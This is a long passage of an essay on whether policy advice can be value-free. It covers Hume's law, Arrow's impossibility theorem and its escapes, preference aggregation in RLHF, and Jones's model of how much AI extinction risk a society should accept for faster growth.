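According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, most twentieth-century readers took Hume to mean that no evaluative conclusion validly follows from purely factual premises. Some also took him to mean that moral judgements don't state facts. Others think he was explaining how people first acquire ideas of virtue and vice, which requires feeling as well as reasoning. On that reading, someone who already has these ideas can draw moral conclusions from facts about how a person's character affects observers, as Hume often does.

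In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Charles Pigden defends a narrower reading, on which Hume denied only that logic alone can take us from "is" to "ought". Logic alone can't take us from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife" either, because we also need the definition of "bachelor". Pigden points out that Hume felt no need to argue for his claim, which makes sense if Hume was relying on a widely accepted principle of eighteenth-century logic, that a valid conclusion contains nothing that wasn't in the premises. Hume also defined virtue as whatever gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, so he can't have thought that moral words were impossible to define. He was attacking the orthodox view that people could prove moral truths from self-evident axioms.

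Qu argues in *Laying Down Hume's Law* that Hume ruled out every kind of inference from "is" to "ought", including those that fall short of proof. This reading draws on parallels with Hume's argument about induction.

### Prior's dilemma

Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, defended Hume's law in 1949 and attacked it in 1960. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, sets out Prior's attack as a dilemma about two arguments. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

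| Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Tea is popular in England. | Either tea is popular in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. |
| Either tea is popular in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Tea is not popular in England. | All New Zealanders ought to be shot. |

Both arguments are valid, meaning that their conclusions must be true if their premises are. If the either-or statement is normative, then in the top argument a normative conclusion follows from a fact about tea. If it isn't, then in the bottom argument a normative conclusion follows from two premises that aren't normative. Either way, the simple version of Hume's law is false.

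No adviser could use this. If she establishes the either-or statement by observing that tea is popular, she can't then use the argument that requires tea to be unpopular. But defenders of the law can't simply declare such cases exceptions. Alasdair MacIntyre pointed out that unless some general principle supports the patched law, we have no reason to expect it to survive the next counterexample.

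### What Pigden and Russell proved

Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, proved such a principle. If a term appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, it is vacuous, meaning that we could replace it throughout the conclusion with any other term of the same grammatical type and the argument would still be valid. For example, if tea is popular in England, it follows that either tea is popular in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. We learn nothing about hedgehogs from this argument, and likewise we learn nothing from Prior's about what anyone ought to do.

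The proof works because premises can't restrict the meaning of a term they don't contain. If replacing the term could make the conclusion false, we could reinterpret the original term in the same way. The premises would still be true but the conclusion would be false, so the argument would be invalid.

The same principle explains why the short argument for delay fails. If we could derive "we ought to delay" from the two-point reduction in risk by logic alone, we could also derive "we refuse to delay".

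Pigden's theorem treats "ought" as an ordinary term like "hedgehog". Many logicians instead treat it as a logical word like "not" or "all", and have built systems called deontic logics around it. To defend his theorem, Pigden has to deny that these are genuine logics.

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell avoids this drawback. Her proof uses a set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, some of which count as ideal. "We ought to delay" is true if we delay in every ideal world. Russell calls a statement normative if changing only which worlds are ideal could turn it from true to false. "The delay lowers the risk by two points" is not normative, because it stays true whichever worlds are ideal.

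Russell proved that non-normative premises never entail a normative conclusion, unless their truth guarantees the conclusion whichever worlds are ideal. If the premises are true but changing which worlds count as ideal would make the conclusion false, the premises would stay true after the change because they aren't normative. The argument could then have true premises and a false conclusion, so it is invalid.

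This handles both of Prior's arguments. The top one falls under the exception, because if tea is popular, the either-or statement is true no matter which worlds are ideal. The bottom one has normative premises, because if tea is unpopular, the either-or statement is true only if all New Zealanders ought to be shot, and that depends on which worlds are ideal.

The exception also covers a more useful argument, which George Mavrodes raised in 1964. Many philosophers think that "ought" implies "can". If they're right, and a company can't recall the copies of a model that people have downloaded, then it isn't true that the company ought to recall them. An adviser can therefore use facts alone to rule out impossible options, but not to rank the rest. Facts alone entail a normative conclusion only when it holds by every possible standard of what is ideal. "We should delay" doesn't meet that condition,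 because by some possible standards the ideal is to release the model at once.

Another challenge is that two policies plausibly can't differ in value unless they also differ factually. The facts would then settle which policy is better, so a complete description of them might seem to entail the answer. Pigden replies that the link between a kind of fact and a value isn't a truth of logic, even if it could not have been otherwise. An analyst with a complete description of both policies would still need to know which facts make a policy better.

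### Searle's promise

Neither theorem excludes an argument that gets from "is" to "ought" through the meanings of words. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to construct one from a promise:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones promised Smith the money.
3. So he took on an obligation to pay it.
4. So he is under that obligation.
5. So he ought to pay.

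Jones's words count as a promise only under certain conditions. For example, both men must understand English, and Jones must not be joking or acting in a play. Searle argued that these are ordinary matters of fact. He thought it true by definition that promising is a way of taking on an obligation and that people ought to meet their obligations, other things being equal. His conclusion that Jones ought to pay doesn't depend on what Jones wants.

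The phrase "other things being equal" might involve a hidden value judgement, since deciding whether Jones has a good excuse often requires one. Searle answered that sometimes nobody has a reason against paying, so there is nothing to evaluate. He added that he could move the phrase into the conclusion and still derive an "ought" from an "is", namely "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay".

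Antony Flew's *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) gave what became the standard objection. An observer can report the fact that Jones did what people who accept the institution of promising call "promising", and no "ought" follows from it. But if the observer says without reservation that Jones promised, she has accepted the institution herself, including its rule that people should keep their word. Flew compared this with words such as "infidel". Someone may meet all the factual conditions for what a religious group calls an infidel, but an outsider can report this without accepting the group's view of infidels.

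Searle anticipated this kind of objection. He granted that anyone can describe promising from the outside, but denied that this undermines the argument when people use its words in the ordinary way. He thought that whether we should have the institution of promising is a separate question from whether someone within it ought to keep a promise. Flew's objection still seems right, because Searle needs the factual conditions to be enough to show that Jones promised, and also needs it to be true by definition that Jones ought to keep his promise, and these can't both hold. Searle therefore needs a further premise, that people ought to keep their promises, though hardly anyone would reject it.

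Searle's derivation would not help much with AI policy even if it worked. Suppose a company has promised a government not to release a model until outsiders have finished testing it. By Searle's argument, the company ought to wait, other things being equal. But other things are not equal if the model could help stop an epidemic, and Searle agreed that such cases typically require a value judgement.

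### Dropping the "if"

Weber and Robbins wanted experts to take their clients' goals as given and advise on how to achieve them. An analyst can use facts alone to support advice such as "if you want to lower the risk by two points, delay for a year", which looks like a recommendation. But she will have difficulty supporting "delay for a year" from facts alone once she removes the condition.

Suppose a fraudster wants to empty pensioners' bank accounts, and the most effective way is to use AI to imitate their grandchildren's voices. In a sense, if he wants to empty the accounts, he should imitate the grandchildren. He does want to empty them, but it doesn't follow that he should imitate anyone.

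The advice may mean only that imitation is the most effective method. It is then a positive claim, and adding the fact that the fraudster wants the money doesn't turn it into a recommendation. Or the advice may rest on the principle that people ought to take the most effective means to whatever they want. This principle would let the analyst drop the "if", but it is normative, and the fraudster's case makes it hard to accept as a moral rule.

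A defender could say that this "ought" is about rationality, not morality, and that the fraudster would be irrational to want the money and ignore the best way of getting it. Hume thought reason can't assess people's ends, and that even someone who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch his finger isn't unreasonable. Scholars disagree about whether he thought reason at least requires people to take the means to their ends. But even if reason does require that, the requirement doesn't help an adviser choose between ends. "If you want less risk, delay" and "if you want new treatments sooner, release" may both be good advice, but a minister who wants less risk and earlier treatments can't follow both.

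### Value judgements that depend on facts

Facts can still be useful when people's values differ, because some value judgements depend on facts. Sen (1967), in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, called a value judgement basic for a person if she would hold it whatever the facts were, and nonbasic if some change in the facts would lead her to give it up.

"We should delay the model for a year" is nonbasic for almost everyone who believes it. Suppose a supporter learns that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead, raising the chance of a catastrophe by three percentage points instead of lowering it by two. She would probably stop supporting the delay, even though her values had not changed.

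According to Frontline's *Recognition of complexity leads to humane solutions*, Sen doubts Hume's law partly because basic judgements are rare. One of the article's examples is a white American who regards privileging white people as a basic value of civilisation but might still change his mind. Such cases don't refute the law. If a forecast changes the mind of someone who supports delay, it does so because she also thinks that a lower chance of catastrophe is better. Someone who hoped for a catastrophe would draw the opposite conclusion from the same forecast.

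The distinction still matters in practice, because people often can't tell whether their own judgements are basic. An analyst can ask the supporter whether she would still want a delay if it made a catastrophe more likely, or if it caused 50 million deaths instead of five million. If she answers no to either question, her judgement is nonbasic. If she answers yes to both, some fact nobody has mentioned might still change her mind. We can therefore show that a judgement is nonbasic, but we can never be sure that one is basic. Even if Robbins was right that a disagreement about ends leaves no room for argument, people can rarely know that their disagreement is about ends.

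### Value-free and objective

The argument for delay needs an evaluative premise, but that premise doesn't have to be arbitrary. Here, a claim is objective if its correctness doesn't depend on what the person making it feels or wants. "It is wrong to torture people for fun" is a value judgement, but it may well be objective. A forecast can contain no value judgements and still be distorted by the forecaster's hopes.

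Pigden gives a good argument that the gap between "is" and "ought" is no reason to conclude that value judgements are just expressions of feeling, or that they are all equally good. Russell's proof also applies to other gaps in logic, including the one between the past and the future. However many tests a company has run, the results don't entail that its next model will behave well. Nobody concludes from this that claims about the next model are just expressions of feeling, or that all forecasts are equally good. There may be other reasons to draw these conclusions about value judgements. We can check a forecast by waiting, for example, but no later event will show whether lowering the risk was worth five million lives.

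Past tests can be good evidence about the next model without entailing anything about it. Facts might support a recommendation in a similar way, though the broad conclusion that Qu finds in Hume would, if correct, rule this out. But an analyst who treats five million deaths as evidence against a delay already relies on the judgement that deaths are bad.

Moral realists think some value judgements are true regardless of anyone's opinion. On this view, an adviser can be wrong about whether lowering the risk is better than preventing the five million deaths, just as she can be wrong about the size of the risk. Some realists, called naturalists, think ordinary facts, perhaps about human wellbeing, make such judgements true. Pigden argued in 1989 that naturalists can accept Hume's law. Logic alone can't take us from "the glass contains water" to "the glass contains H₂O", but chemists discovered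 that water is H₂O. Similarly, being better might turn out to be the same thing as producing more wellbeing. An adviser who ranked policies on that basis might be objectively right, but her ranking would not be value-free, because it would rely on a disputed claim about what is good.

Expressivists think that someone who calls the delay better is expressing an attitude, such as approval, rather than describing a fact. On a simple version of this view, "it is right to keep promises" means something like "hurrah for keeping promises". That would explain Hume's law, since a cheer can't be the conclusion of a valid argument. But Pigden points out that the law doesn't support expressivism, because it has a simpler explanation, which is that valid arguments never add new content, moral or otherwise.

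Expressivists can criticise an attitude for resting on a false belief or for being inconsistent, so they don't have to treat every attitude as equally good. If an executive counts deaths abroad when judging a competitor's model but ignores them when judging her own, they can call her inconsistent whether or not there are moral facts.

The choice between realism and expressivism makes little difference to an adviser's work until she has no arguments left. Suppose she and a minister agree on all the facts and are both consistent, but he still thinks immediate release is better. A realist should conclude that at least one of them is mistaken and treat his disagreement as some reason to doubt her own view, whereas an expressivist may conclude that they want different things and look for a compromise or a vote. A realist may need a vote too, because knowing the moral facts would not give her the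 right to decide for a whole country.

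## What Arrow's theorem shows about ranking policies

An analyst who can't settle a disagreement about values by argument could try to rely only on the values of the people the policies affect. She would ask each person to rank the policies, combine the rankings by a fixed rule, and report the result as society's ranking. Every input to the rule would be a fact about someone's preferences.

Majority voting is the obvious rule. In the three-policy example, where the groups are of equal size, it gives these results:

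| Comparison | Winner | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now or test | Now | Early users, workers | Exposed people |
| Test or withhold | Test | Early users, exposed people | Workers |
| Withhold or now | Withhold | Exposed people, workers | Early users |

Now beats test, test beats withhold, and withhold beats now, each by two groups to one. Whichever policy the government chooses, two-thirds of the people would prefer one particular alternative. Each group's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the analyst combines the rankings. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this possibility in 1785.

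If the government held two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining policy in the second, the order of the votes would decide the outcome. An analyst who chose the order would therefore be choosing the policy. If people vote first on *now* against *test*, *now* wins and then loses to *withhold*. If they start with *test* against *withhold*, the final winner is *now*, and if they start with *withhold* against *now*, the final winner is *test*.

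### Arrow's conditions

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. He wrote down conditions that a good rule should meet and worked out which rules could meet them, rather than examining rules one at a time. The table gives the conditions in their modern form, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014). The members of each group agree, so we can treat each group as one voter.

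| Condition | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted preferences | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings | It must cover all 2,197 combinations of rankings that three voters could have |
| Social ordering | The result is a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties | It can't put now above test, test above withhold and withhold above now |
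| Pareto | If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher | If all three groups came to prefer testing to immediate release, testing would have to rank higher |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Society's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two | The workers can't change the order of now and test by moving withhold up or down their list |
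| No dictator | There is nobody whose strict preferences society always follows, whatever others want | The early users can't get their way on every pair in all 2,197 cases |

A complete ranking compares every pair of options. A transitive ranking that puts A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also puts A at least as high as C. The figure of 2,197 is 13 × 13 × 13, where 13 is the number of ways to rank three options when ties are allowed.

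Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. A rule that copied the early users' ranking would meet every condition except the ban on dictators.

### Why the conditions conflict

*Elegant proof of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* sets out Amartya Sen's version of the proof in three steps. It uses the idea of a decisive group, whose members determine how society ranks any two options whenever they agree, whatever everyone else prefers.

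A group that can impose its preference on one pair of options can do so on every pair. Suppose some group gets its way on now against test when everybody outside it prefers test. Let everyone in the group rank now first, test second and withhold third, and let everyone outside rank test above the other two. Society puts now above test, because the group gets its way, and test above withhold, because everybody does. By transitivity it must put now above withhold. We assumed nothing about how the outsiders rank now against withhold, and by independence it doesn't matter where anyone puts test. The group therefore gets its way on now against withhold too, whatever the outsiders prefer. We can repeat this argument to extend the group's power to every other pair.

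A decisive group with more than one member also contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose the early users and the exposed people are decisive together, and everyone has the preferences in our example. Both groups prefer test to withhold, so society does too. There are then two possibilities:

1. Society puts now above withhold. Only the early users prefer this, so they have got their way against everybody else, and by the previous argument they are decisive on their own.
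2. Society puts withhold at least as high as now. Since test is above withhold, test must also be above now. Only the exposed people prefer this, so they are decisive on their own.

By the Pareto condition, all the voters together are decisive. We can therefore split the group, keep a part that is decisive, and repeat until only one voter is left, who is a dictator. The theorem requires a finite number of voters because the splitting might never end with infinitely many. *Theory Arrow* gives a complete version of the argument for the proof-checking program Isabelle.

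### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow proved that no rule meets his conditions for every combination of preferences, but a rule can still work well for the preferences people actually have. If the workers came to agree with the early users, for example, majority voting would rank now first, test second and withhold last, with no cycle. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion.

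The theorem also doesn't apply to a choice between two options. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority voting is the only rule for such a choice that treats voters equally, treats the options equally, and responds in the right direction when someone changes her mind. A vote on whether to release a model this month could meet all of May's conditions, although somebody would have to choose that question over others.

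James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow expected a society to have consistent preferences, as if it were a person. A democracy can manage without a ranking of every option if its citizens accept the decisions that its procedures produce. Arrow replied that transitivity prevents the outcome from depending on the path taken to it, as it did when we changed the order of the votes. Relaxing transitivity slightly doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences have to be transitive but ties don't, every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives some group its way whenever its members agree on a strict ranking, and lets each member veto any strict ranking she opposes.

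Sen (1999) gives another reason not to despair in *The Possibility of Social Choice*. Theorists single out a rule by adding conditions until only that rule satisfies them all. Adding one more condition may then leave no rule, so we should expect impossibility results to lie very close to useful ones. The important question for Sen is whether the conditions are reasonable.

Whether Arrow's conditions are reasonable is partly an ethical question, and Arrow himself called them "value judgments". An analyst who keeps four of them and gives up the fifth has decided which one matters least. Even if all five were compatible, she would be making value judgements, because she would need a reason to impose them. If a law already prescribes the rule for ranking policies, she can avoid this by reporting only what the rule produces, but she can't call the winning policy better without endorsing the rule.

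### Restricting preferences

Duncan Black found in 1948 that majority voting never cycles when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose we can line up the policies from least to most cautious: now, test, withhold. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite policy on the line and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top.

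The early users and the exposed people fit this pattern. The workers don't, because they prefer both ends of the line to the middle. If the government kept the retraining fund open during the year of testing, the workers might well prefer testing to immediate release, and testing would then beat each of the other policies by two groups to one.

Whether preferences are single-peaked is a question of fact, and discussion can change the answer. In 2013 Christian List and colleagues presented evidence that deliberation sometimes gives people's preferences more of a common structure. But escaping the theorem this way still requires value judgements. Even when there is no cycle, the analyst needs a reason to follow the majority, which may gain very little from a policy that does the minority great harm. And if a few people's preferences don't fit the pattern, leaving those preferences out would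 mean deciding that they don't count.

Sen points out that majority voting is especially prone to cycles when people are dividing something and each wants the largest possible share. Suppose three voters have to share $300 of gains from AI. An equal split loses to $150, $150 and nothing, because the first two voters gain. That split loses to $210, nothing and $90, because the first and third voters gain. But that one loses to the equal split, because the second and third voters gain.

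### Dropping independence

The Borda count gives points for each place in a voter's ranking. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, our three policies tie. This avoids the cycle, and the tie seems fair because the three rankings are symmetrical.

Now suppose the government adds a fourth option, testing for two years, which everybody considers worse than testing for one. A first place is now worth 4 points and a last place 1. The result depends on where people put the new option:

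| Ranking of the two-year test | Now | Test for one year | Withhold | Test for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody puts it last | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Early users and exposed people put it just below the one-year test, and workers put it last | 8 | **9** | 7 | 6 |

Nobody's opinion of the original three policies changes in the second row, but a one-year test now wins. This breaks Arrow's independence condition and gives power to whoever draws up the list. An official who wanted immediate release could make that policy win in the same way, by adding a slightly worse version of it.

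*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) argues that sensitivity to other options also has advantages. If a voter ranks several options between two others, this is some evidence that she sees a large difference between those two. Under Arrow's condition, a voting rule cannot use that evidence. Maskin proposes a weaker condition, which lets society's ranking of two options also depend on how many options each voter places between them. This still prevents the kind of vote splitting in which a third candidate takes first-place votes from a similar one and someone else wins as a result. Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this weaker condition together with several others that nearly all voting rules meet. His proof assumed a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025)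 extended the result to finite numbers of voters.

This is a good argument against Arrow's condition, but it doesn't make the Borda count neutral. Inferring strength of preference from places assumes that, before seeing the rankings, an observer has no reason to expect any option to differ from the others. That assumption fails if somebody has padded the list with near copies. Maskin also notes that the count implies a comparison between people, since one voter who puts an option two places above another cancels two voters who put it one place below.

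In the second row of the table, the early users and the workers each put immediate release one place above a one-year test, but they are outweighed by the exposed people, who put the test three places above release. If a year's wait would hurt the early users far more than immediate release would hurt the exposed people, the count would not show this. Treating every place as worth the same is a choice of weights, just as counting every dollar equally is.

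For a similar reason, the theorem does not apply to the function that Fleurbaey and Mongin built from shares of money and computing time. The function uses people's preferences about shares that nobody has proposed to give them, and Arrow's condition would rule out using those preferences.

Under some other rules, voters grade each policy, for example as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", and the policies are ranked by their median grades. Such a rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem didn't cover this way of voting. But if one person's "acceptable" is another's "terrible", the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result much like Arrow's applies. To avoid that, the analyst has to assume that people's grades are comparable.

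### Comparing people's wellbeing

Arrow used only rankings because he agreed with Robbins that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's made no sense. Sen investigated in 1970 what would happen if a rule could use more information. Suppose these numbers measure each group's wellbeing under the three policies:

| | Now | Test | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early users | 100 | 80 | 60 |
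| Exposed people | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Workers | 45 | 40 | 50 |
| Sum | **165** | 150 | 135 |
| Lowest | 20 | **30** | 25 |

An analyst might know only how each person's own gains and losses compare, for example that a year's wait is half as bad for an early user as withholding the model would be. Sen proved that this knowledge doesn't remove the impossibility. Without a common scale, we could multiply all the early users' numbers by ten, leave the others alone, and still have the same information. The early users' loss from waiting would then be 200 instead of 20, so we can't use its size to judge whether it outweighs the exposed people's gain.

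Comparing wellbeing between people does remove the impossibility. The utilitarian rule, which adds up wellbeing, ranks "now" first, "test" second and "withhold" last. The worst-off-first rule ranks "test" first, "withhold" second and "now" last. Both rules always give a ranking without cycles, respect unanimous preferences and have no dictator. They also meet a version of independence, because the order of two policies depends only on people's wellbeing under those two.

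These rules require different kinds of comparison. To apply worst-off-first, the analyst must know who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. The utilitarian rule requires her to compare gains and losses, but she doesn't need to know who is worse off. If we added 1,000 to all the exposed people's numbers, the utilitarian ranking would stay the same, because their gains and losses wouldn't change. But the workers would become the worst off, so an analyst using worst-off-first would choose withholding.

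Rough comparisons of people's gains and losses are often enough. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans. We can accept this even if we can't measure each Roman's gain or loss on an exact common scale.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this kind the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem. This seems right for choosing policies, because any rule that ignores the size of people's gains and losses will sometimes give absurd results. But such information doesn't produce a value-free ranking. Even if all the numbers in the table were facts, the analyst would still have to choose whether to rank policies by the sum or by the lowest figure, and the two favour different policies.

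More information doesn't remove every restriction on that choice either. Roberts (2006) finds in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even rules that use comparisons of both levels and differences of wellbeing must ignore a range of distributional issues. People may also disagree about who is worse off. The analyst then needs a way to combine their opinions, which Sen notes looks like another problem of social choice.

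### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about preferences between gambles seems to settle the choice in favour of the sum. Suppose an early user is indifferent between a year of testing and a gamble with a 60% chance of immediate release and a 40% chance of withholding. If we assign 1 to immediate release and 0 to withholding, her utility for testing is 0.6.

Harsanyi made three assumptions:

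1. Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which guarantee that we can construct such numbers and that a person ranks gambles by their average utility.
2. Society's ranking of gambles satisfies the same axioms.
3. If everybody is indifferent between two gambles, society is too.

He proved that society's ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities:

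W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

where the a's are fixed weights. If society must also prefer any gamble that somebody prefers and nobody disprefers, the weights are all positive.

To see why, suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann gets a utility of 1 and Ben 0, or Ann gets 0 and Ben 1. Each has an average utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain outcome that gives each of them 0.5. Society must then be indifferent too. But society's value for the toss is the average of its values for the two unequal outcomes, so its value for the equal outcome must lie exactly halfway between them. A weighted sum has this property for every gamble, but worst-off-first doesn't, because it gives the equal outcome a value of 0.5 and each unequal outcome a value of 0.

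The theorem leaves the weights open. Suppose that each group's best policy scores 1 and its worst 0, and that gambles give the following utilities for the policies in between:

| | Now | Test | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early users | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Exposed people | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Workers | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.3 | **1.6** | 1.5 |
| Total with double weight for early users | **2.3** | 2.2 | 1.5 |

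Testing ranks higher if everyone's utilities have equal weight, but immediate release ranks higher if the early users' utilities count double. People's choices between gambles can't show whether those utilities should count double, so the analyst still needs comparisons between people.

Sen raised a deeper objection in the 1970s, which John Weymark developed in 1991. Harsanyi's numbers represent people's preferences between gambles and may not measure wellbeing. Suppose everybody is cautious, so that a person's utility is the square root of her wellbeing. A sum of utilities is then a sum of square roots of wellbeing. In the earlier comparison of Ann and Ben, maximising that sum led to a different outcome from maximising total wellbeing. Harsanyi's theorem still holds in this case, so it can't by itself show that society should maximise total wellbeing.

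Harsanyi thought that choices between gambles reveal how important outcomes are to people, because someone who takes a risk must think the possible gain is worth it. This is somewhat plausible, but a bold person and a cautious one could benefit equally from a new model and still accept different gambles. Maskin doubts that attitudes to risk are morally relevant when a social choice involves no uncertainty. Most choices about powerful AI involve a lot of uncertainty, so people's attitudes to risk seem relevant there, but they still don't show how to weigh a cautious person's loss against a bold person's gain.

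Harsanyi's second assumption is also open to an ethical objection, which Peter Diamond made in 1967. When two patients have equally strong claims to the only dose of a drug, many people think tossing a coin is fairer than simply giving it to one of them. But the assumption implies that if society is indifferent about which patient gets the drug, it must also be indifferent between simply giving it to one of them and tossing a coin.

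### Did Arrow ask the wrong question?

Ian Little argued in 1952 that Arrow's theorem had little to do with welfare economics. Arrow wanted a rule that would work for any preferences people might have, and his independence condition links the results for different sets of preferences. Little thought economists only needed to rank policies for people's actual tastes. If those tastes changed, there would be "a new world and a new order", and the new ranking need not resemble the old one.

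Abram Bergson argued in 1954 that welfare economics advises citizens on the basis of explicit ethical values. He thought Arrow's problem instead concerned a public official who has no values of her own and wants only to carry out other people's values, using some rule for collective decisions.

One answer came in 1976, when Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved impossibility theorems that use only one set of preferences. They replaced independence with the condition that if each person's preference between one pair of options matches their preference between another pair, society must rank both pairs the same way. Samuelson ridiculed this condition, with good reason. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is poor. Paul favours a proposal to move money from Peter to him, and Peter opposes it. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, Paul would still favour moving more money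 to himself, and Peter would still oppose it. The condition would require society to treat the two transfers alike.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a better answer came from Sen and from Fleurbaey and Mongin, who pointed out that Little's argument doesn't depend on how many sets of preferences we consider. An analyst can have a ranking ready for every possible set, as Arrow wanted, without requiring any connection between the rankings. She then drops the independence condition, so the theorem no longer applies.

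Little and Bergson were therefore right that Arrow didn't refute their kind of welfare economics. But their defence doesn't help an analyst who hoped to get a ranking from preferences alone. If no fixed rule connects preferences to rankings, something else has to determine which ranking is right for the preferences people actually have, and for Bergson that was a set of ethical premises. Arrow's theorem does apply to Bergson's neutral official, who is very close to the value-free evaluator.

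### Training AI on many people's preferences

AI developers face a version of this problem when they train models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then adjusts the main model so that its answers score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under idealised conditions the standard method ranks answers as the Borda count would. It therefore tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, and adding near copies of an answer can change the scores. In practice the reward model has to use one formula for all answers, and it can then rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. Strength of preference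 is also hard to infer. If each annotator makes only one comparison, people who barely care can look the same as people who are evenly split and care a great deal. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each annotator would be enough to tell these two groups apart.

Majority cycles occur here too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that, for general preferences, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of annotators grows. One response is Nash learning from human feedback, which can choose at random among several answers, with probabilities set so that people don't, on average, prefer the answers from any other mixture. In our example, it would give each policy a one-in-three chance. This makes more sense for a chatbot that answers millions of questions than for a government that has to decide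 once. Another response is to let developers choose the social objective openly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows how to build in objectives other than total welfare, and compares the consequences using real people's preferences about matters such as kidney allocation and food donations. But no objective can correct for leaving out people the developer never asked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on the pooled judgements of an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't follow society's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends replacing combined preferences with standards for each system's role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system, though somebody would still have to decide who has a stake.

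## How the value of extra income changes the acceptable risk from AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. A journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*, and Wolfers borrowed its framework for his own calculation. Jones's argument is purely theoretical, and he calls its figures for the risk "completely made up". This makes it convenient for testing how much value assumptions matter, because we can hold the facts fixed and change only γ.

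Suppose a society can use an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. While it does, income grows at a rate g of 10% a year, but each year there is a 1% risk, δ (delta), that the AI kills everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones treats this as a single gamble. The society chooses a number of years, T, and then immediately either dies out or enjoys the higher income for ever.

If today's income counts as 1, T years of use raise it to e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). The society should choose T to maximise

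e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

where u(c) is a person's wellbeing in a year with income c, and death counts as zero. Another year of use has an expected cost of δ × u(c), because it brings a δ chance of losing everything. It also brings g × c extra dollars, each worth u′(c). The society should continue until the cost equals the gain, which happens when

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of income. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' income. Population and the discount rate cancel because they multiply the cost and the gain equally.

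Jones estimates that a year of life is now worth about 6 times what the average American consumes in a year. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million for someone with 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so the value of a year of life rises relative to annual consumption. γ determines how quickly this ratio rises from 6 to 10.

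| γ | Value of a year of life at income c | Income when the value reaches 10 | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

The facts are the same in every row, but someone with a γ of 1 should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while someone with a γ of 2 should accept only a 4% chance. With a γ of 1, the society should keep taking the risk for a gain much larger than the roughly 18-fold rise in American income per person since 1870.

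When γ is 2, wellbeing on Jones's scale is 6 today and cannot rise above 7, however rich people become. Extra income can therefore raise wellbeing by at most a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero.

### When different values give the same answer

If the AI is twice as dangerous, with δ at 2%, the society should stop when a year of life is worth five years' income. A year of life is already worth six, so the society should never start, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

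The boundary is g ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. It doesn't depend on γ, because γ describes how the value of life changes as people get richer, and they haven't yet got richer when they first decide whether to use the AI. For the same reason, people with any of the three values of γ would agree to start if the risk were 1% a year. They would disagree only after 2.4 years, when those with a γ of 3 would want to stop.

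A regulator who knew the risk was at least 2% could therefore advise against using the AI without deciding whether γ is 1 or 3. As with airbags, each side supplies its own value premise, and both premises happen to support the same policy.

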